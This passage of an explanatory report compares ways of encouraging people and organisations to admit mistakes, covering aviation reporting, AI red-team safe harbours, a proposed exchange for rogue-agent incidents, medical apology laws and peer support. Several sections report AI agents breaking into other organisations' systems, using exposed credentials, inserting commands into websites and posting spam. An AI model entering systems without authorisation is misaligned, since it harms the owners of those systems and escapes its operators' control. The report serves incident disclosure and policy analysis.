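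The EU's protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It is the only one of these rules in force that can protect a person who goes to the press. According to the appendix to OpenAI's policy, the person is protected only if they reported through official channels and did not get proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that involving the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

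None of these rules waives the penalty for a reporter's own mistake. Under California law, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard will protect some people whose mistake was only an excuse for firing them, but a serious mistake could be a legitimate reason. The EU directive removes liability for making the report, but generally not for the conduct itself.

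OpenAI's policy comes closest to addressing honest mistakes. It bars retaliation for concerns raised in good faith, lets staff report anonymously, and states that they can go to an outside authority without informing the company. It counts violations of AI policies as misconduct only if they are *intentional*, so an engineer who breaks one by accident has not committed misconduct on that ground. Excluding accidents in this way is part of a just culture. However, the section on security lists bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data without mentioning intent, and an engineer whose error let an agent escape might well have done one of these.

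The policy also says that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to manage poor work, but an employee who has just admitted an error can't easily tell whether a bad review is for the error or for admitting it. According to OpenAI (2026), talking to journalists without authorisation is misconduct, and trade secrets stay confidential except in legally protected reports. The simplest improvement would be to promise that staff who promptly report an unintentional error will not lose pay or their job because of it, with conditions as clear as those of ASRS. The company could exclude recklessness and repeated violations, as the FAA does.

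### Safe harbours for outside testers

An outside red-teamer's position is closer to the pilot's than to the whistleblower's, because reporting a flaw may mean admitting to a breach of the company's terms of service. Laws against retaliation by employers don't protect outside testers, because the company doesn't employ them. A *safe harbour* can help by giving testers a form of immunity for their own conduct, in which the company promises not to sue or ban those who act in good faith and follow stated rules.

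Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises in their 2024 paper on red-teaming: not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to protect testers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and asked developers to set up programmes to receive the reports. Stanford CRFM's summary of that paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), says that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, and that others tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. The group therefore wants a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. A promise from one company would not protect a tester who also found the flaw in a competitor's model.

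Software security offers some evidence on whether such promises work. In a 2016 survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. Later that year, the US Defense Department promised not to pursue people who probed its public websites within set rules. It received nearly 3,000 valid reports of flaws in about a year. As in Denmark, the promise coincided with another change. The department also opened its first standing channel for such reports, which may have encouraged hackers to report as much as the promise did.

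Safe harbours are also limited because a company can promise not to sue, but it can't stop prosecutors or the owners of other systems from taking legal action. When Trajectory Labs' agents attacked Epoch AI's website, a promise from the model's developer would not have stopped Epoch from suing. This kind of safe harbour also wouldn't encourage a tester to admit missing a dangerous flaw, because it covers how people look for flaws, not how well they do it.

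### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most direct attempt to copy the aviation system for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia launched in July 2026, published a draft proposal for SAFE on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The alliance came under the Linux Foundation's governance in September, but SAFE was still a proposal, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

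Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a confidential report to SAFE would be due within four business days, a public factual report within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of repairs within 90 days. Members would keep prompts, logs and records of the agent's actions, which an Nvidia executive compared to an aircraft's flight recorder.

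| | ASRS | SAFE as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, a public body that can't punish | An exchange built around its members |
| Penalties | The FAA waives some | No waiver |
| Events that did serious harm | Outside the protections | Members must report them |
| What the public sees | Reports without names | Some factual reports and recommendations |

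Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that reveal damaging details. The alliance relies instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia said there had been "very little pushback". That habit is a reasonable starting point, but companies usually share information about attackers. A company whose own agent broke into someone's network would be describing its own fault, and nothing in the draft would stop the victim from suing. The lack of pushback is also less impressive because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the best-known incidents that summer, did not belong to the alliance in August, as Cybersecurity Dive points out.

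Accascina's main criticism of the draft is that no public institution would receive reports as NASA does, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, without the company involved having the final say over publication. The history of ASRS supports him, since reports rose when they started going to a body that pilots trusted. One possible recipient is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that sets technical standards and, like NASA, does not police the industry. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that it host a voluntary, anonymised database.

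A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas outsiders often learn of an AI failure only when the company tells them. The chance of getting caught, d in the rule, is therefore lower for an AI company than for a pilot. This would make a waiver worth less to the company, so adding aviation's immunity to SAFE might bring in fewer reports than its advocates expect, unless outsiders also become better at detecting failures.

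Protection matters most for near misses. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell, a security director, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes the story of an agent that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. They are also the events outsiders are least likely to discover. A company would need a reason other than fear of getting caught to report them, so reporting would have to involve very little effort or risk.

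Confidentiality would help, but it is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. A report of a near collision could come from any of thousands of pilots, while the details of an unusual agent failure may point to one company and a team of ten. The technical records are also sensitive. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts for *Beyond Predictable Paths* on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, and some warned that reports could leak data or that attackers could target the reporting system.

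SAFE would also give individual engineers little new protection. Its members would be organisations, so a report could reach the exchange only after an employee had told the company, and the draft's promise to focus on learning instead of blame would not bind that employee's manager. NASA deals directly with pilots and gives them proof of their report to show the regulator. To protect engineers in a similar way, SAFE would have to accept reports from individual employees or require its members not to punish staff for honest mistakes they report.

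## Whether admitting fault costs more than hiding it

An organisation that protects staff who report mistakes may still hide those mistakes from the people harmed, because telling them could be expensive. Supporters of openness in medicine say that many patients sue because they are angry or nobody will tell them what happened, so a frank explanation and an apology remove much of their reason to sue. Sceptics reply that many patients never find out that a mistake harmed them, and that a hospital that tells them gives them grounds for a claim.

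The dispute also matters for internal reports, because a manager who expects every admitted error to end in court has a reason to hope staff keep quiet, and staff can often tell. The evidence so far does not clearly show that laws protecting apologies have saved money, and they may have made lawsuits against some doctors more likely. Hospital programmes that combine an apology with an explanation and an offer of payment look safer, at least in the hospitals that chose to adopt them.

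### Which words an apology law protects

When an American patient sues a doctor, the patient's lawyer can normally use what the doctor said after the injury as evidence. Apology laws exclude some of those statements. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) counts 39 states with such a law, plus the District of Columbia. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more freely and that patients who received an apology would sue less often or settle more readily.

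Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'm sorry you're in so much pain. I gave you the wrong dose." Most state apology laws protect only sympathy, so the patient's lawyer can't quote the first sentence to a jury but can quote the second. A smaller number also protect admissions of fault, so the lawyer can't quote either sentence. Colorado's law explicitly covers statements of fault. Under California's, an admission of fault can be used in court even when it comes with an expression of sympathy.

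A law that protects only expressions of sympathy doesn't cover a doctor's description of an error, which is a necessary part of disclosing it. Broader laws protect only what the doctor says, so the patient can still prove the mistake from medical records, other witnesses and expert opinion.

### Two studies of apology laws

The best-known result in favour of apology laws comes from a 2011 study by Ho and Liu, who used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national record of malpractice payments since 1991. Payments to patients were $32,342 (13%) lower in states with an apology law than in other states, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017). These figures imply an average payment of roughly $249,000 without a law. The difference was largest for obstetric claims, at $125,000, followed by anaesthesia claims, at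 $87,000.

The data bank covers only cases that ended in a payment, so a lower average is hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 injured patients each receive $250,000 before their state passes an apology law. After it passes, another 100 receive the same amount, but apologies also alert 20 people to smaller errors, and each of them receives $50,000. The average payment falls 13%, to about $217,000, while the total rises from $25 million to $26 million. Nothing shows that this happened in the states Ho and Liu studied, but the average alone can't rule it out.

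McMichael and colleagues could see more of what happened because they obtained claims data from a large national malpractice insurer. The data covered 90% of the physicians in one specialty, which the insurer did not allow them to name. For physicians who regularly performed surgery, apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment. For physicians who did not, the laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

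| | Ho and Liu | McMichael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | National record of payments | One insurer's claims |
| Size | 234,826 cases | 3,517 claims, 2004–2011 |
| Physicians covered | Many specialties | One specialty, about 75% surgeons |
| Claims that ended without payment | Missing | Included |
| Result | Lower payments | No substantial effect for surgeons, more lawsuits and higher payments for others |

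The missing claims, those that ended with neither a lawsuit nor a payment, made up 27.5% of claims in the insurer's data, according to Vanderbilt University's *Apology laws don't help doctors avoid malpractice payouts*. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether a law has led more people to complain.

The insurer's data are therefore the better guide to whether apology laws reduce the overall cost of malpractice, but they also have weaknesses. The unfavourable result depends on the quarter of physicians who were not surgeons, in a single specialty that may be unusual. The risk to any one doctor was also small. About 2.6% of the physicians faced a claim each year, and a law that raised that by half would have brought it to only 3.9%.

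Both studies also measured the effect of laws, which may differ from the effect of apologies. Vanderbilt University notes that the researchers could not tell which doctors had apologised and assumed that the laws led to more apologies. Some doctors may not have known about their state's law. Others may have known that it protected only expressions of sympathy and stayed vague about the cause, leaving patients suspicious and without an explanation. The studies can't show what would happen if doctors routinely gave patients a full account.

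### When an apology tells a patient something new

McMichael and colleagues suggest that apology laws affected surgeons and other doctors differently because their patients differed in how much they already knew. A patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury is likely to suspect the surgeon, but one whose doctor overlooked a test result may simply blame the disease, and an apology could be the first sign that anything went wrong. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence.

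A small calculation shows how this could outweigh the calming effect of an apology. As in the rule for when a person reports, let d be the chance that the mistake comes out anyway. Let c be the chance that a patient who discovers it without the hospital's help will sue, and a the chance that a patient who receives an explanation and an apology will sue. Silence leads to a lawsuit with probability d × c, and openness leads to one with probability a. Openness therefore means fewer lawsuits when

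a < d × c

The table uses invented values of 0.5 for c and 0.3 for a, so the apology prevents 40% of the lawsuits that informed patients would otherwise bring.

| Chance that the patient finds out anyway | Lawsuits per 100 errors with silence | Lawsuits per 100 errors with openness |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 30 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 15 | 30 |

The apology soothes patients equally in all three cases, but openness reduces lawsuits in the first and doubles them in the last. The 60% row matches the result for surgeons, and the 30% row resembles the result for other doctors. The explanation is plausible, but nobody measured what these patients knew.

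The total cost depends on the size of awards as well as the number of lawsuits. If juries award more against hospitals that hide mistakes, openness could still save money in the 30% row, provided that a lawsuit after concealment costs more than twice as much as one after an apology. The hospital's saving from silence in that row also leaves injured patients to bear the cost of the harm, because they never learn that they could make a claim.

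### Experiments on whether apologies calm people

The calculation depends on apologies making people less likely to sue, and recent evidence casts doubt even on that. In *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits*, Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) began with 3,815 Reddit posts about disappointing medical care. In 55 cases, the writer later posted about the same event in a legal forum, which the researchers treated as a sign that the writer was thinking of suing. The original posts rarely mentioned an apology, so the researchers turned to experiments.

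The researchers chose ten of the stories and edited each to be about the writer's mother or father. They then made four versions of each story, one with no apology and three with an added sentence in which the medical caregiver expressed remorse, admitted responsibility or offered to repair the damage. In the first experiment, 395 Americans rated the physical and emotional damage on seven-point scales and their intention to sue on an 11-point scale. In the second, 720 others read pairs of stories and chose the one in which they would be more likely to sue.

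None of the three apologies had a significant overall effect in either experiment. In the statistical model from the first experiment, with both damage scales at their midpoints, the estimated effect of an apology on the intention to sue ranged from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.1, depending on the type of apology. One additional point of emotional damage raised that intention by 0.84 points.

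One result in the second experiment fits the sceptics' view. Physical damage influenced the choice to sue slightly more when the caregiver had admitted responsibility (p = 0.04). But this was one of 12 tests of whether an apology changed the effect of damage. If apologies made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result.

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a sentence of regret does little to calm people. They are weaker evidence about a real conversation in which a doctor explains the mistake, answers questions and returns the next day with more information. The participants also imagined a decision about a parent, and none had to find a lawyer or spend years on a case.

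The experiments also don't test whether an apology reveals a hidden mistake, because readers of every version of a story already knew about the disappointing care. They suggest that a brief apology has a small calming effect, while the insurer's data suggest that, for some patients, the information in an apology may matter more than its calming effect.

### How a communication-and-resolution programme works

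An apology law makes it legally safer to say certain words, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what happened or pay for the harm. A communication-and-resolution programme is a hospital's standing commitment to do both. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, describe its main parts. In practice the process runs roughly as follows:

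1. Someone on the staff reports the harm internally.
2. The hospital tells the patient that something has gone wrong and shares what it knows so far.
3. The hospital investigates and explains its findings to the patient.
4. The hospital and its insurer decide whether the case meets their criteria for compensation, above all whether care fell short.
5. If it did, the hospital apologises, takes responsibility and offers compensation without waiting for the patient to sue. If it did not, the hospital explains why.

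Many programmes also support the clinicians involved. The order of the steps means that patients hear from the hospital before the investigation is finished, and the hospital does not have to guess at the cause in that first conversation.

In theory, a hospital that admits its mistakes and offers compensation should spend more than one that stays silent. It pays some patients who would never have discovered the mistake, and it gives others the information they need to reject its offer and sue. Supporters expect savings elsewhere, because the hospital no longer pays lawyers to deny clear mistakes and a patient with a reasonable offer has less to gain from years in court.

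### What happened to claims in Michigan and Massachusetts

A 2010 study compared claims at the University of Michigan Health System before and after the system began disclosing errors and offering compensation. The table gives the results reported by Cardoso and colleagues.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
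| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Average monthly liability costs fell by 59% (95% confidence interval 34% to 74%). Legal costs and payments to patients fell by similar proportions.

The sceptics' prediction of more claims and higher costs was clearly wrong for Michigan in this period. It is harder to say how much of the fall the programme caused, because the study had no comparison hospitals. The state had also made it harder to sue since 1994, before the programme began, by capping damages, requiring six months' notice before a lawsuit, and changing the rules for expert witnesses. Those reforms could have reduced claims even without the programme.

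In *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed individual cases at two academic medical centres and two of their community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. They report that 91% of the events the programme handled did not meet the criteria for compensation, and 5% led to malpractice claims or lawsuits. The median payment was $75,000.

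The 5% figure is less reassuring for a clinician who has made a serious mistake than for a hospital. In every 1,000 events, about 90 would qualify for compensation and 50 would lead to a claim or lawsuit. If all 50 came from those 90, more than half of the patients who qualified would have claimed or sued. If patients were equally likely to claim whether or not care had fallen short, only 5% of those who qualified would have done so. The true share is probably somewhere in between, so a nurse who knows that she gave the wrong drug should not assume that her own risk is one in twenty.

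Unlike the Michigan study, a later study by Kachalia and colleagues compared trends at hospitals with a programme, four in Massachusetts, with trends at similar hospitals without one. Liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of them, but the programme made no significant difference to the other outcomes.

This is the best evidence here that openness need not cost more, though the result is more modest than Michigan's. A small rise in costs can easily go unnoticed in trends at four hospitals, because claims are infrequent and a single large payment can change a year's total. A hospital considering such a programme has good reason to expect the programme won't be ruinous, but should not count on cutting its liability costs by more than half.

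Arbel-Groissman and colleagues, however, count a 2012 study of disclosure programmes with generous compensation offers among those that found mixed or no significant effects. A large early offer can make a patient wonder what the hospital is trying to avoid.

The hospitals in these studies also chose to be open. Their leaders probably cared more about disclosure than most, and their patients may already have trusted them. Mello and colleagues found that the Massachusetts hospitals followed the programme's protocol well, and they give reassurance about costs only to hospitals that keep their promise to offer compensation. A hospital that disclosed mistakes and apologised but didn't offer compensation might do worse than one that stayed silent, because its patients would know about the mistake and still have to sue to get any money.

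### Whether these programmes bring more errors to light

Most of these studies measure little beyond claims and costs, which are what hospital lawyers and insurers care about. They seldom show whether clinicians admitted more mistakes. Claims could fall by a third while clinicians hid as many mistakes as before, if the hospital handled the known ones better. Evidence of good adherence to a protocol has the same limitation, because it covers only events that someone had already reported to the programme.

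A 2015 study by Santos and colleagues measured reporting in five American labour and delivery units that introduced standard practice guidelines, better documentation, a policy on reporting and disclosing events, and regular audits with feedback. Over about two years, staff reports of unintended events rose from 43 to 84 per 1,000 births, according to Cardoso and colleagues. High-risk malpractice events fell from 14 to 7 per 1,000 births.

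These are rates per birth, so a busier ward can't explain the rise in reports. More harm per birth could explain it, but that's unlikely because high-risk events fell. The share of reportable events that staff reported would have almost doubled if the rate of those events had stayed the same, and nearly quadrupled if that rate had halved along with the high-risk events.

That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that telling patients about errors made staff more willing to report them. The units changed four things at once, and feedback or clearer definitions of a reportable event could account for much of the rise. The study had no comparison group and counted staff reports, not conversations with patients. To test this, independent reviewers would need to compare patients' charts with staff reports and records of what staff told patients, before and after a hospital adopted a programme.

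Programmes may also reassure hospitals more than clinicians. A settlement that saves the hospital money can still leave a doctor with a payment recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank. The Massachusetts clinicians supported their programme but wanted its staff to keep them better informed, much as the Kuwaiti hospital staff wanted feedback on their reports. A doctor who admits a mistake and then hears nothing for months has little reason to feel that the admission was safe.

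### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

AI companies faced a similar choice in 2026, when their agents entered other organisations' systems during training and tests. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its old records for similar cases. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

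OpenAI sends a notice when one of its models has bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission or affected the availability of the organisation's services. Some agents used exposed passwords or keys, or inserted commands into websites. Others posted messages on outside sites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information involved was meant to be public, so a notice does not prove that anyone's private data leaked.

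The search resembles the chart reviews that hospital auditors use to find unreported harm, except that OpenAI is searching its own records, about 50 petabytes of them. AI systems narrow down the possible cases before human investigators examine them, and the computing costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI also decides what counts as a case, and outsiders can't check what the search missed.

In June an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI said that the model ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials, but that the company had found no evidence of access to medical records (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

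OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August and told the agency on 10 September, nearly four weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had only emailed a generic government inbox. Notices to the four Australian bodies whose sites the agents had visited went out between 10 and 24 September, so at least one arrived after his announcement.

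OpenAI said it had waited to tell the government because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A communication-and-resolution programme avoids this delay by separating the first conversation from the final explanation. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that a model had probably entered its portal, and sent the details later. The agency could then have changed the exposed credentials while OpenAI was still investigating.

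Measured against a hospital programme, the notices had some of the same elements but not all of them.

| Element | Notices in general | Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Telling those affected | Yes, as the review found cases | Yes, but late |
| Explanation | Public summaries without names | A detailed public account |
| Apology | Unclear, since most notices are private | Yes, in public |
| Compensation | None announced | Support and security funding, but no announced payment for losses |

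*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes public summaries that leave out the names of the affected organisations. Hospitals do much the same when they tell a patient about an error but don't tell the newspapers. The organisations may want anonymity, since a notice can reveal a weakness in their security. But anonymity also makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the explanations were adequate.

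In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," and said that its models had accessed websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The second statement is a considerable admission, because a plaintiff in a hacking case would usually have to prove that the access was unauthorised. California's apology law is unlikely to protect such statements, because it covers sympathy over a person's pain, suffering or death in an accident, not unauthorised access to a government data portal. Some Canadian provinces protect admissions of fault in almost any civil dispute, so a law that covers an AI company's apology is at least possible.

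### Compensation and lawsuits over AI agents

OpenAI offered Australia money for future security. It promised the affected agencies dedicated support, credits from a $1 billion global fund for cyber defence, and a task force to recommend improvements. These may be worth more to the agencies than a cheque for a few days' work, but they are not compensation for the harm already done.

No AI company appears to have published a standing commitment to compensate outsiders harmed by its agents, though some may have paid privately. The nearest equivalents protect customers against a different risk. Since 2023, for example, OpenAI has promised to defend some paying customers against copyright lawsuits over its products and to cover their costs. Companies can therefore promise in advance to pay for certain harms, but the owner of a website hacked by an agent has no contract with the developer and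 would depend on the developer's goodwill or the courts.

Courts have only begun to consider such cases. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI was sued in September 2026 over attacks by its agents, while Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. The state wants civil penalties and stronger safeguards, according to *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026), which notes that the hacked company ordinarily pays for the cleanup. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack other people's systems.

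The California case is poor evidence that openness invites lawsuits. Smalley and Greig report that Hugging Face made the breach public first and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. The victim already knew about the incident, as a surgical patient often does, so staying silent probably would not have kept it out of court.

The 100 or so notices are a better test. Many recipients had probably not noticed the agents, or had seen odd traffic without knowing its source. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A notice gives its recipient the same information. For recipients who knew nothing beforehand, d was close to zero, so openness should increase claims most among them.

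Claims may still stay rare, because many of the incidents did little damage. A university whose public web page received a few stray messages has almost nothing to recover and would lose money by suing. If few recipients make claims, the notices will cost OpenAI little, but other companies will learn little about what admitting a serious incident would cost them. They would learn more from knowing how many recipients with real losses asked for payment, what OpenAI gave them, and whether they had detected the agents before the notice arrived.

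## Whether peer support leads people to report

Legal protection and compensation programmes can make it less risky to admit a mistake, but they do little for someone too ashamed to admit it. *Peer support* addresses shame more directly. It offers confidential help from trained colleagues to a worker distressed by harm they helped cause, the "second victim" of Wu's essay. Advocates often say it makes patients safer as well as helping staff. For it to make patients safer by increasing reporting, support must reduce distress, and less distressed people must report more. Researchers have often studied whether support reduces distress, with mixed results, but they have barely tested whether it leads to more reports.

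### From the call to the follow-up

Two American programmes have served as models for others. The University of Missouri's health system set up forYOU in 2007, and Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore began developing RISE (Resilience in Stressful Events) in 2009. An 18-month-old girl, Josie King, had died at Johns Hopkins in 2001 after a series of medical errors, and years later some of the staff who had treated her still felt that they had been made scapegoats. Relias Media's *Program Offers Psychological First Aid, Support to HCWs Following Traumatic Events* describes how RISE works:

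1. A worker calls RISE, which has a trained colleague on duty at all hours.
2. The colleague usually replies within 30 minutes and arranges to meet in private, if possible during the same shift.
3. They talk for 49 minutes on average. The colleague listens, helps the caller see the event in context and asks what has helped them cope before, but does not tell them what to do.
4. If the caller is in severe or lasting distress, the colleague refers them to professional care.
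5. The supporters meet from time to time to discuss their experiences, using the little information they keep.

The supporters are volunteers, including physicians, social workers and especially nurses. They attend a one-day workshop and practise on invented cases. Johns Hopkins chose colleagues over counsellors because staff had said in a survey that they wanted to talk to someone who understood their work. Johns Hopkins Armstrong Institute's *Using the RISE Toolkit Preview* (2013) advises hospitals to start preparing a programme like this six to 18 months ahead and to appoint a part-time coordinator.

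*Improving Patient Safety*, a 2015 white paper by Miller, Scott and Hirschinger, describes the Missouri programme's three levels of support. Managers and colleagues in the same unit offer immediate reassurance. Trained supporters then meet the person one to three times, for 15 to 30 minutes each time. They refer anyone who needs more help to a psychologist, chaplain or other professional.

### Why supporters stay out of the investigation

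RISE supporters have no contact with investigators, risk managers or the caller's own manager. "We do not report to anyone," Wu told Relias Media. An investigator's findings could later count against a worker, so a worker who expects a supporter to pass things on has good reason to say little. Miller and colleagues report that two professionals at the University of North Carolina turned down support because they feared the conversation could come out in a lawsuit. The hospital then brought its programme under the reporting privilege in the 2005 patient-safety Act and banned any record of the conversations.

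Missouri separates the two less strictly. The office that handles patient safety and risk also coordinates forYOU, and its staff refer people they meet during investigations. The programme instead limits what supporters learn. University of Missouri Health System's *Leadership-For YOU Team Activation-Policy* (2015) tells them to focus on the person rather than the details of the case and to keep no personal notes.

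If investigators refer a nurse to a peer supporter, the hospital already knows about the event, so the support comes too late to affect whether she reports it. Support can reveal a hidden error only if the person who hid it asks for help and then decides to tell someone else. Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, describe a programme in a children's health system that recorded 331 referrals. Workers referred themselves in 31% of cases, while managers and the quality-and-safety team made 51% of the referrals. Support could still make people more willing to report their next mistake, or reassure colleagues who hear how the hospital treated them.

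### Whether support reduces distress

RISE received 119 calls in its first 52 months, or about two a month. Some came from groups, so the calls involved about 500 people. Only about five calls (4%) concerned medical errors. Most followed other upsetting events, such as a patient's death or an assault on staff. Even if every caller who had made an error had reported it, the hospital would have gained very few reports.

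The people who know RISE seem to like it. Dukhanin, Edrees and colleagues (2018), in *A Second Victim Support Program in Pediatrics*, surveyed the paediatric department before the programme began and again about three years later. In the second survey, 50 of the 54 people who had used RISE or knew someone who had (93%) said they were very likely to recommend it. But only about 23% of the department's roughly 900 employees answered the survey, and people who thought little of RISE may not have bothered. The share who knew that the hospital offered support rose from 41% to 60%, but some respondents still described a culture of blame, and others said they had no time to talk.

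A later study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Peer support for nurses as second victims* (2019), compared nurses who had used RISE with nurses who had not. Most nurses knew about the programme, but few had used it. Those who had used it reported more resilience but also more burnout. We can't conclude that RISE caused either difference, because nurses chose whether to call.

Suppose 80% of callers are burnt out when they call, and talking to a colleague reduces this to 65%. If 50% of the other nurses are burnt out, a survey taken afterwards will show more burnout among callers, even though the programme helped them. Self-selection can also make a programme look better than it is. Nurses who cope well may be more willing to ask for help, in which case callers would have reported more resilience than other nurses even without RISE.

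The financial case for RISE has a similar weakness. According to Relias Media, a cost model for nurses at a 1,000-bed hospital estimated that the programme saved more than $22,000 for each nurse who called, or $1.81 million a year. That works out to about 80 callers a year. The savings come from nurses not quitting or taking time off, so they depend on how many would have done so without RISE. Nobody can observe that directly, and comparing callers with nurses who never called would have the same self-selection problem.

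Randomly assigning people to support would solve this problem, but researchers have rarely done so. Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding 'second victims' in healthcare*, reviewed studies published from 2010 to 2022 and found eight that tested the effects of peer-support programmes, with mixed results. In the one randomised trial, staff with and without the programme had recovered equally well after six months. One trial can't rule out a benefit, but it does show that many people recover without the programme, so a fall in distress after support is weak evidence that the support helped. By contrast, staff at an Indonesian hospital rated its safety culture more highly after a programme began, and their ratings were higher than those at a comparison hospital.

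In a more favourable result from the children's health system, 63% of distressed staff who had been offered support reported burnout, compared with 75% of those who had not. This comparison depends less on who chose to seek help, but managers may have offered support more often in units that already treated staff well. Peer support probably comforts many of the people who use it, and staff clearly want it, but the evidence that it speeds recovery is weak.

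### Why relief might not lead to reports

Peer support could in theory make people less likely to report. Shame (H in the rule for when a person reports) discourages reports, and guilt (G) encourages them. If nothing else changes, support makes a report more likely only if it reduces shame more than guilt.

In the earlier example, B + dS was 6 and R + H was 7, so a nurse who felt no guilt stayed silent. If a conversation with a colleague cuts her shame from 5 to 2, R + H falls to 4 and she reports. Another nurse would have reported because his guilt of 3 more than made up the difference. If a colleague convinces him that the error was not his fault, his guilt falls to zero, and if he still dreads telling anyone, he stays silent.

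Research on burnout gives mixed support to the idea that distressed people report less. At one US veterans' hospital, nurses with more burnout were less likely to report mistakes that had done no harm, but no less likely to report harmful events. *Exploring Frequency of Event Reporting as Perceived by Intensive Care Unit Nurses* found that nurses in Oman with a stronger sense of accomplishment, which burnout tends to erode, described more frequent reporting. Depersonalisation, the emotional detachment that often comes with burnout, had no such link. These are correlations, and overwork could cause both burnout and missing reports even if distress has no effect on reporting.

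### The few studies that looked at reports

The Missouri health system came closest to comparing reporting with and without support. In 2007, 2009, 2012 and 2013, it surveyed staff and asked those distressed by a safety event whether anyone in the system had supported them. Miller and colleagues give average scores for nurses and allied health staff on a 1-to-5 scale.

| What staff rated | Distressed, with support | Distressed, without support | Not distressed |
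|---|---|---|---|
| How often staff report events | 3.26 | 2.87 | 3.53 |
| Whether the response to errors is non-punitive | 3.33 | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Teamwork within the unit | 4.14 | 3.42 | 4.01 |

Supported staff rated all 12 aspects of safety higher in the survey, but the gap was smallest for reporting, at 0.39 points. The white paper's text calls all 12 differences statistically significant, but its table marks all except the one for reporting. The question about support also covered help from anyone at work, and the averages include answers from 2007, before forYOU began. The pattern could easily arise because a kind manager both comforts staff and makes it safe to report. The scores also measure staff's impressions rather than the number of reports.

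In 2020 and 2021, a hospital in Granada, Spain, made support part of its investigation of serious events, so every worker involved spoke to a trained colleague. Reports to its serious-event programme rose by more than 31% compared with earlier periods, according to Cobos-Vargas, Pérez-Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Second Victim Support at the Core of Severe Adverse Event Investigation*. They "strongly believe" that a better safety culture after the scheme began contributed to the rise. But they had no comparison hospital, and the pandemic was changing hospital work at the time. They also say that most staff did not know the procedure existed, so it is unlikely to have persuaded many of them to report.

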